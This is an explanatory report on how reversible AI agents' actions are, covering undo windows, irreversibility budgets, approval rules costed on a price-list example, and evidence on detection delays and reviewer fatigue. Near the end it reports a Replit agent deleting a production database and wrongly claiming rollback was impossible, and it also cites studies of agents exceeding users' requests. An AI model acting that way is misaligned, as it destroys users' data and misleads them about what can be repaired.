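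The 60% applies only at the moment of the report. If the company usually discovers mistakes after a day, two of the five actions will still be recoverable by then, and after three days only the folder will be. To make the report more useful, the company could compare each window with its usual detection delay and review the actions in order of their deadlines, starting with the sale price.

The countdown also leaves out dependents. If a colleague copied the new price into a newsletter one minute after the report, the horizon would still show about three minutes left.

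### What the simulated scenarios show

Revoco's benchmark has 57 scenarios in a simulated company, 18 harmful and 39 harmless. Revoco prevented or recovered from the harm in 15 of the 18 harmful scenarios (83.3%) and raised no false alarms in the harmless ones. A recovery counts only if the simulated world matches its state from before the harm, which is a stricter test than trusting the undo's own success message. But the November 2026 experiments showed that an undo can pass such a comparison by deleting a colleague's later work.

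The developer also wrote the software and most of the test scenarios. When the developer added harmless tasks from an outside collection, the false-alarm rate was at first 16.2%. Two undo instructions used input names that the developer had guessed, and the developer's own scenarios had passed because they used the same guesses. The undo plans could never have run with the tools' real inputs. Correcting the instructions removed the false alarms.

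Similar errors may remain elsewhere. By August 2026 the developer had tested the undo instructions on real software for only one of eight groups of tools, the one covering files, Git and shell commands. In that group, all 11 undo procedures that a drill could test restored the earlier state. The instructions for the other seven groups, including those for SAP and Workday, came from the software makers' documentation, and nobody had run them on a live system.

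A companion package, *irredux*, used Revoco to classify 119 simulated steps and found 83 reversible, 19 compensable, 3 irreversible and 14 unknown. Its documentation combines the last two groups and reports that 14.3% of agents' traffic "cannot be taken back". This doesn't contradict the 0.8% that Anthropic measured, because Revoco couldn't classify 14 of those 17 steps and the scenarios weren't a sample of real work.

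### From a fixed score to a charge for each action

Undo windows tell a company which actions it can still take back. A budget limits the total loss from those it can't. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed an early version for military agents. Every tool call gets a score ι between 0 and 1, where 0 means fully reversible and 1 fully irreversible. After t calls, the agent has used

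I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

and once this total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5.0 each and a joint limit of 25.0. If every call scores 0.5, a drone must pause after ten calls, and the group as a whole after fifty.

The rule is simple enough for a commander to follow during a mission, and it catches a series of small steps that would each pass a gate. But people set the scores beforehand, and although a score may reflect how urgently someone would have to reverse an action, it doesn't change afterwards. A change to an hourly rate that scored 0.1 on Monday would still count as 0.1 after payroll had run.

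Revoco has its own budget, which scores each call instead of the tool, so deleting a file uses more of the budget when versioning is off. Reversible actions use none of it, and a successful undo restores what the action had used. In a simulated run of six irreversible bank transfers, with an approver who agreed to everything, an alarm that looked for suspicious patterns let four transfers through before it had enough evidence. A budget of 1.5 let two through, and a budget of 0.8 let only one through. The documentation doesn't mention deducting from the budget later if an action was reversible at first but its undo window has since closed.

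*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows from insurance. Before each risky action, the runtime calculates a reserve against the possible loss relative to a safe alternative, such as a draft for human approval. The action goes ahead only if enough reserve capital remains. This puts a price on risk instead of an abstract score, but covers only one agent's sequence of actions at a time.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) extend the account to all of a company's agents. They define an action's charge as the loss that remains over a chosen period after the company has used every available means of compensation and recovery. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so they charge a cautious estimate, which the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time.

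In their main example, agents buy goods, and the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average. The average loss is therefore 25%, but the charge is 52%. An order for $20,000 has an average loss of $5,000 and a charge of $10,400. The runtime handles it as follows:

1. Reserve: before the agent places the order, the runtime adds $10,400 to the balances of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. If any balance would exceed its limit, the runtime refuses the order.
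2. Confirm: when the order goes through, the reservation becomes a permanent charge for the current budget period.
3. Cancel: if the agent drops the order or successfully compensates for it, the runtime returns the charge.

The runtime checks and reserves budget in a single operation, so two agents can't both use the last $10,400. With a company limit of $250,000, it would allow 24 such orders. Their charges would total $249,600, and their total loss would average $120,000, or 0.48 times the limit.

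### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents over 1,000 time steps. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had a limit on how often it could buy. For 50 of the steps, news of a price rise made every agent a hundred times as likely to order. At the stated rates, the agents would propose about 125 orders during those 50 steps and about 24 during the other 950.

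The simulation compared the budget with the agents' individual limits and with a circuit breaker that stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the company's $250,000 limit.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Individual limits only | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker that observes losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker that observes losses at once | 1.03 |
| Irreversibility budget | 0.48 |

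Without the irreversibility budget, the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, even though every order passed the agent's own limits. The budget kept the loss below the company's limit in every run. The difference grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit without a budget, but a thousand lost 48 times the limit.

The circuit breaker works poorly when losses are detected late. When losses are visible immediately, it overshoots only slightly, because it trips after the order that crosses the limit. With a delay of 50 steps, the rush is over by the time its losses become visible, and the breaker does hardly better than no shared control. A lower threshold would prevent the small overshoot, but it would make up for the delay only if it were so low that routine orders tripped the breaker.

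The extra loss in this test comes entirely from new orders placed during the delay. Earlier orders don't become harder to cancel, because the simulation gives each one a fixed recoverable share. In a real company, suppliers would also ship goods before anyone noticed the problem, so a delay would probably cause a larger loss than in the simulation.

The budget limits orders regardless of merit, so it can also block ones that may well be sensible, such as those placed before a price rise. It allowed all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of those during it, and afterward it held up ordinary purchases until the next budget period. Letting a human approve a limited number of extra orders restored purchasing after the rush to 93% but added $75,000 of knowingly accepted loss. A larger budget would also allow more orders, but at twice the limit the company overspent in up to 33% of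 runs.

The simulation's charges were correct because the researchers knew how much money each kind of order would return. When they halved the charges in one test, the loss exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning in the accounts. Charges that were too high led to refusals, which people notice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

### Should the charge rise after the action?

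Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call "dependency-aware pricing" the main open problem. They are concerned that many losses may grow together, which is a separate issue from dependents. If a price shock makes all suppliers refuse refunds, the recoverable share might fall from 75% to 25%. The 24 orders above would then lose $360,000 on average, while the accounts still showed $249,600. When the researchers simulated such a fall during the rush, the loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

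The proposed remedy is to detect the common cause and raise the charge for the next order. This works only if detection is almost immediate. With a delay of five steps, the loss still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the cause. Orders that have already gone through keep their old charge, and during the rush the agents propose about 25 orders in ten steps, enough to use up roughly a whole budget at that charge.

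The same difficulty arises with a single action when later actions depend on it. In an invented example, a company has a budget of €10,000 for losses from its agents' mistakes, and it counts every change against that budget as if the change might be wrong. On Monday, an agent changes the hourly rates of 50 employees. Correcting a wrong rate costs €5 before Wednesday's payroll run and €300 afterwards.

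If the charge covers only the period before payroll, the 50 changes cost €250 and all go through. On Wednesday the possible loss jumps to €15,000. The company could raise the charges then, which would correct the accounts and stop the agent from taking further risks, but it would be too late to refuse any of the 50 changes.

The company could instead choose a one-month period, which the definition of the charge allows. Each change is then charged at €300 from the start, so the agent can make 33 changes and the other 17 must wait for a human. This is safe but too cautious, like a planner who counts every order as shipped, because until Wednesday each mistake would cost only €5 to fix.

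A better approach would be to charge the payroll run itself against the budget. The agent makes all 50 changes on Monday. Before payroll runs, the runtime recalculates the charges and finds that they would exceed the budget by €5,000. A person then has to check at least 17 of the changes. Once they confirm that a rate is correct, its charge can drop to zero because there is no mistake left to pay for. This takes as many reviews as the monthly charge, but the agent doesn't have to wait, and the reviewer can do all 17 together on Tuesday.

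This requires the runtime to know about the closing event in advance and be able to act before it. When a dependent appears without notice, such as a customer who reads a wrong price, the runtime can raise the charge only afterwards. The higher balance would still be a useful signal to review the action before more people rely on it.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't test charges that change after commit, and their simulation leaves out refunds. They guarantee only that the balance, as measured by the charges, will stay within the limit, and they exclude losses from "stale prices". A charge that is correct on Monday but only half the true figure by Thursday would presumably cause the same silent overspending as the charges they set too low.

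They suggest comparing charges with records of completed transactions, which show how much money the company recovered. For dependents, the company would also need to record how soon other people and programs began using each result, and how many hours they spent fixing problems.

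## Approval rules compared on one worked example

To decide in advance whether an action needs approval, a company has to estimate how quickly a mistake becomes harder to correct. In this example, a wholesaler's agent edits a shared price list. Salespeople and programs use the list to write quotes. Each quote with a wrong price is a dependent of the mistaken edit, and somebody has to sort it out with the customer. All figures are illustrative.

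| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that an edit is wrong | 1% |
| Cost of putting the old price back | $5 |
| New dependents | 0.5 an hour |
| Cost of repairing each dependent | $200 |
| Cost of a human review, which catches every error | $2 |

If nobody reviews a wrong edit and somebody notices it D hours later, an average of 0.5 × D quotes will contain the wrong price. Correcting the list and the quotes then costs 5 + 100D dollars. Only one edit in a hundred is wrong, so the expected loss per edit is

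L(D) = 0.01 × (5 + 100D)

The loss is $0.05 if somebody notices the wrong price at once, and it grows by $1 an hour to $48.05 after 48 hours. It equals the $2 cost of a review after 1.95 hours. Exempting the edit from review therefore saves money only if the company notices wrong prices within about two hours on average.

Real error rates are hard to estimate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, while Kraishan's rates for two other agents were 6.1% and 14.5%. Reverts are also a poor measure of errors, because developers fix many faults in other ways. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merged agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with people's, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign of a difference. With a 48-hour delay, the exact rate hardly affects the decision, since a review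 would be worthwhile even if only one edit in 2,400 were wrong.

### When dependents attract more dependents

In the simple model, dependents arrive at a constant rate. But a colleague might copy a wrong price from a quote into a catalogue, and other people might then use the catalogue. Suppose each dependent attracts another at a rate of 0.1 an hour. With N dependents, new ones arrive at 0.5 + 0.1N an hour, and after t hours there are

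N(t) = (0.5/0.1) × (e^(0.1t) − 1)

| Hours until discovery | Dependents at a constant rate | Expected loss | Dependents that attract others | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $2.05 | 1.1 | $2.26 |
| 8 | 4 | $8.05 | 6.1 | $12.31 |
| 24 | 12 | $24.05 | 50 | $100.28 |
| 48 | 24 | $48.05 | 603 | $1,205.15 |

The break-even point falls only slightly, from 1.95 to 1.78 hours, so the decision to review the edit would usually be the same. But a wrong decision does far more harm if nobody notices the error for two days.

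A constant rate is plausible when people read the list directly and nobody reuses their quotes. Growth through copying is more plausible when one result becomes the input for the next, as in software or a chain of agents. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents each built 73 software features in stages, working on top of their own earlier code without being told when a stage had failed. The agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. Harder tasks probably explain some of that difference, but when Wang and colleagues traced the failures, they found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. They chose stages that depended on one another, so the test shows how errors spread along a chain, not how often such chains form.

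Exponential growth also can't continue for long. A small wholesaler's staff could hardly produce 603 quotes and copies in two days, and growth slows once most of the people who might use the price have done so. Arrivals can also be much less even than either formula assumes. For example, there may be none overnight and then hundreds at 6 a.m., when a program sends quotes to every customer.

### How late people notice errors

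Few independent studies measure how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed. The closest is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests caught almost none. Wu estimates that noticing such failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. However, all the failures came from one system, Wu included only those that had gone unnoticed for a time, and many came from faulty configuration rather than an agent's action.

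One of the 13-hour failures began with an action that looked easy to undo. The agent saved "task complete" notes in a file whose name had a special meaning in the software that ran the agent. As long as the file had anything in it, the software instructed the model to answer with a short code and removed that code from outgoing messages, so users got no replies until somebody found the file.

Ordinary software defects can take much longer to surface. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 cases from open-source projects in which a later change repaired a defect that an earlier one had introduced. The median time between the two changes was 88 days and the mean was 158. The sample covers software changes in general, not specifically agents' work. It also excludes defects that developers fixed by reverting the change, which may be the ones people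 notice soonest. In one case, users had reported the problem by day 23 and developers had fixed it by day 25, so nearly all the delay came before the report.

Agents are unlikely to shorten these delays by checking themselves. Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to eleven models, which completed 60.7% on average, but only 14.8% without the defect that people had later found. When told what the defect was, the models could handle 91.2% of the cases. In a study by Wang and colleagues, agents did not notice their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages after a failure.

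Some errors are obvious immediately. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the systems that run language models, separates loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones that pass every health check. The people on call learn of loud failures within minutes. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who watched Google's Gemini CLI agent try to move files into a folder it had failed to create. The user saw the files were gone and asked for them back straight away, but the agent could not recover them.

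The typical delay is misleading when people notice some errors quickly and others much later. Suppose people notice 90% of the wholesaler's wrong prices within six minutes and the other 10% after 20 days. The median delay is six minutes, but the average is 48.1 hours, and the expected loss of $48.14 per edit is almost the same as if every error took two days to find. A company that records only how quickly it usually notices mistakes would wrongly exempt the edit from approval.

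### Six rules for the same edits

Suppose the agent makes 100 edits, 10 to the live price list and 90 to drafts that nobody else uses. People notice unreviewed errors after 48 hours. Suppose also, for now, that every review catches every error and that approval before an edit takes no time. The table gives the expected cost of each rule, including the cost of reviews.

| Rule | Information needed | Live edit | Draft edit | All 100 edits | Reviews |
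|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exemption for reversible actions | The action's class | $48.05 | $0.05 | $485.00 | 0 |
| Class by the worst later state | The most harmful use that anyone could make of the result | $2.00 | $2.00 | $200.00 | 100 |
| Class by the state expected at detection | Error rate, detection delay, and the arrival rate and cost of dependents | $2.00 | $0.05 | $24.50 | 10 |
| Exemption with a review after one hour | How soon a mistake becomes expensive | $3.05 | $2.05 | $215.00 | 100 |
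| Review when the first dependent appears | When somebody first uses the result | $4.05 | $0.05 | $45.00 | 10 |
| Holding back dependents until a review after one hour | Who is about to use the result, and a way to stop them | $2.30 | $2.05 | $207.50 | 100 |

**Fixed exemption** works well for the drafts and for actions that leave nothing to undo. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a fixed list of tools, such as those for reading files and searching text, that skip its classifier because they can't modify anything. The rule fails on the live list because it puts an edit there in the same class as an edit to a draft. Partnership on AI notes beside its table of fixed classes that early detection "prevents cascading failures", but the classes don't depend on how early detection happens.

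**Classing by the worst later state** protects the live list but requires 90 unnecessary reviews, because somebody could publish any draft. It can also delay urgent corrections. If the old price is already out of date, every quote written during the wait will be wrong. In that case, if 99 of 100 edits are correct, an hour's wait causes an average of about $99 in wrong quotes, while an hour with the agent's edit live but unreviewed causes $1. If the new price doesn't take effect until next month, the wait causes no wrong quotes.

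**Classing by the state expected at detection** is the cheapest rule in the table because it requires review only for edits where a review is worth more than $2. But it depends heavily on the estimates. If the company mistakenly believes it notices wrong prices within an hour, it will estimate the risk of a live edit at $1.05 instead of the true $48.05 and skip the review. The rule also misses a draft that somebody unexpectedly publishes. Better estimates require better records, and Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

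**A review deadline** lets people use the new price immediately, which matters for urgent corrections. It also fits the way many people already work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) says the dominant practice with agents is to check only the finished result, and 52.3% of practitioners in a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they check work after the agent has finished. Reviewing several edits together can also save money. If an hourly batch review cuts the review cost to $0.50 per edit, a live edit waits half an hour on average and costs $1.05 in total, which is less than a separate review beforehand.

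The deadline fails when reviewers miss it. A live edit would cost $15.55 if it waited 13.5 hours, the later median wait in the code-review study by Yu and colleagues. The company must also decide what to do with an edit that nobody reviews in time. Leaving it in place amounts to a fixed exemption, while undoing it automatically would remove 99 correct prices for every wrong one. A safer option would be to block further edits by the agent until the reviewer catches up. A record of undo windows like Revoco's could help set the deadline.

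**A review at the first dependent** requires no forecast. On the live list, the first quote appears after two hours on average, and an error then costs $205 to repair. Each further hour before the review adds $1 to the expected cost. The rule works better when the company knows the closing event in advance. If the only dependents come from the program that sends quotes at 6 a.m., somebody can review the edit at 5:30 for a total of $2.05. The rule works badly when one dependent can do great damage, such as a customer who accepts a wrong price for a year's supply, and it fails if nobody can see the dependent.

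**Holding back dependents** keeps the edit easy to undo, but salespeople have to wait, and the total wait grows with the square of the time until the review. During a W-hour hold, 0.5 × W quotes arrive and each waits an average of W/2 hours. If an hour of waiting costs $1 per quote, a one-hour hold costs $0.25 and a 13.5-hour hold costs about $46, nearly as much as the error the company wanted to avoid. Tracking each resource separately, as Atomix does with its frontiers, would let quotes for other products go ahead. The rule can't stop a customer from acting on a price they have already seen.

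The last two rules work well together. The company could let every edit run and review an edit only when somebody is about to use it, while that person waits. Drafts would need no review, and the 100 edits would cost $25 and cause ten short waits. The software would have to intercept each use, which is possible when a program requests a price but not when a salesperson remembers one.

### Extra reviews and careless approval

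One objection is that more reviews would tire reviewers, which the exemptions were meant to prevent. This problem doesn't appear in the model because every review in it catches every error. If a review catches only a share q of errors, a live edit costs 2 + (1 − q) × 48.05 dollars.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction set by the user. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with an interface that repeated the user's restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. At these rates, a reviewed live edit would cost about $28 with the ordinary prompt and $14 with the more detailed interface. Both costs are higher than the $2 in the table but lower than $48.05.

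With the better interface, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and reviewers refused 14.2% of legitimate requests instead of 8.3%. The study included many more unsafe requests than most real jobs do, and people may pay less attention when only one request in a hundred is unsafe.

Considered alone, reviewing a live edit saves more than it costs if the reviewer catches more than 4.2% of errors. But the more edits a reviewer has to check, the less attention each one gets. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when asked about 10 edits and 30% when asked about all 100. Reviewing everything would then cost $539.50, more than the $485 cost of reviewing nothing. Reviewing only the ten live edits would cost $72.55.

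The evidence that fewer requests lead to more careful reviews is mixed. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default, but 76.6% were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This suggests that people can still concentrate on a few important requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, simulated a day with 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action. Others first wrote standing rules, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They had mostly told the system to ask them, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, they approved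 133 when asked. The two designs differed in other ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the drop in blocking, but it wasn't enough to make people careful.

An approval gate therefore needs to show why approval is needed. For the price list, it could show that salespeople use the list about every two hours and that the company usually takes two days to notice a wrong price. This is more useful than a simple request for permission to edit a file.

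The company can also offset the cost of new reviews by removing old ones. An irreversible action with a 1% chance of error and a maximum loss of $100 has an expected loss of at most $1, so it doesn't justify a $2 review. A gate that compares expected loss with review cost would exempt the action, while one that considers only reversibility would require a review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only approach that promises both little fatigue and strong security, but found no production system that used it. Claude Code's classifier, now on by default, comes close to this approach, although it doesn't estimate how the loss from a mistake will grow.

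Some users already prefer to step in later. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting helps with mistakes that are visible while the agent works, but it would not catch a wrong price that looks plausible.

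### Actions without dependents, and dependents nobody can see

Most actions probably never gain any dependents, though no study in this area has measured the share. This is an argument against reviewing everything, but a weaker argument for fixed exemptions, because a few expensive cases can outweigh many harmless ones. If the wholesaler can't tell live edits from drafts, reviewing all of them with a perfect reviewer is cheaper than reviewing none once more than about 4% are live. At 10%, the live edits account for $480.50 of the $485 expected loss.

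The objection that dependents are often invisible is harder to answer. Programs leave a record when they read a file, but a salesperson can quote a price over the telephone without leaving one. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code, so a log of only agents' actions would miss most of those commits.

Incomplete records can still be useful. Suppose the wholesaler can detect half of all dependents and is equally likely to detect any of them. On average, two will have appeared by the time it detects the first, and a live edit reviewed at that point costs $6.05 instead of $4.05. If it can detect only one in ten, the cost rises to about $20, still less than half the cost of waiting 48 hours. But the dependents it can't detect usually have something in common. If all quotes for one product go out by telephone, the wholesaler will detect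 none of them, and edits to that product's price will never trigger a review.

Software should therefore distinguish between finding no dependents and being unable to check for them. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records which files an agent derived from others and who received access to them. If that record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe, and the strict version blocks the action. Hossain and colleagues used the record to trace a file back to its sources, but the same links could show what people and programs later made from it.

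Wu describes what happens when tools don't distinguish denied access from an empty result. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied access to the disk. The operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu changed the tools to report denied access separately. A gate that finds no dependents because it lacks permission to read the sales system would need the same change.

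If the company can't track which quotes depend on an edit, it can estimate how quickly such quotes appear by picking 50 past edits and asking the sales staff which quotes used them. Indirect measures can also help. npm's download counts, for example, give a rough indication of a package's private use. Without either kind of estimate, a review deadline is the safest of the later checks because it works even if the company can't see who uses the result.

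### Effects that fade or become easier to undo

Some mistakes cost less as time passes. Suppose nobody copies prices from quotes, and quotes instead expire at a rate of 0.1 an hour each, with no cost once they have expired. The growth formula then changes direction:

N(t) = (0.5/0.1) × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

On average, no more than five quotes still need correcting at any time, and the expected loss at 48 hours is about $10 instead of $48.05. If the company replaces the whole price list every night, new errors also stop spreading within a day.

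Code provides a partial example. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 problems that automated checkers had found in AI-written commits, and only 22.7% were still in the latest version of each project. Most of the problems concerned code that was hard to maintain, and later work often removed them. The share remaining was about the same for commits less than three months old (21.3%) as for those older than nine months (22.8%), which suggests that most of the problems that disappear do so early. Removing a fault doesn't undo any harm it has already caused.

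Undoing an action can also become easier over time. For example, a corrected npm package can make it safe to withdraw the faulty one, or the only person at a company with authority to restore a record may return from holiday. An approval gate designed on the assumption that undoing always gets harder could rush people into a difficult repair when waiting a day would make it easier.

An agent may also be wrong about whether an action can still be undone. Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database and told him a rollback would be impossible. The user tried it anyway and got the data back.
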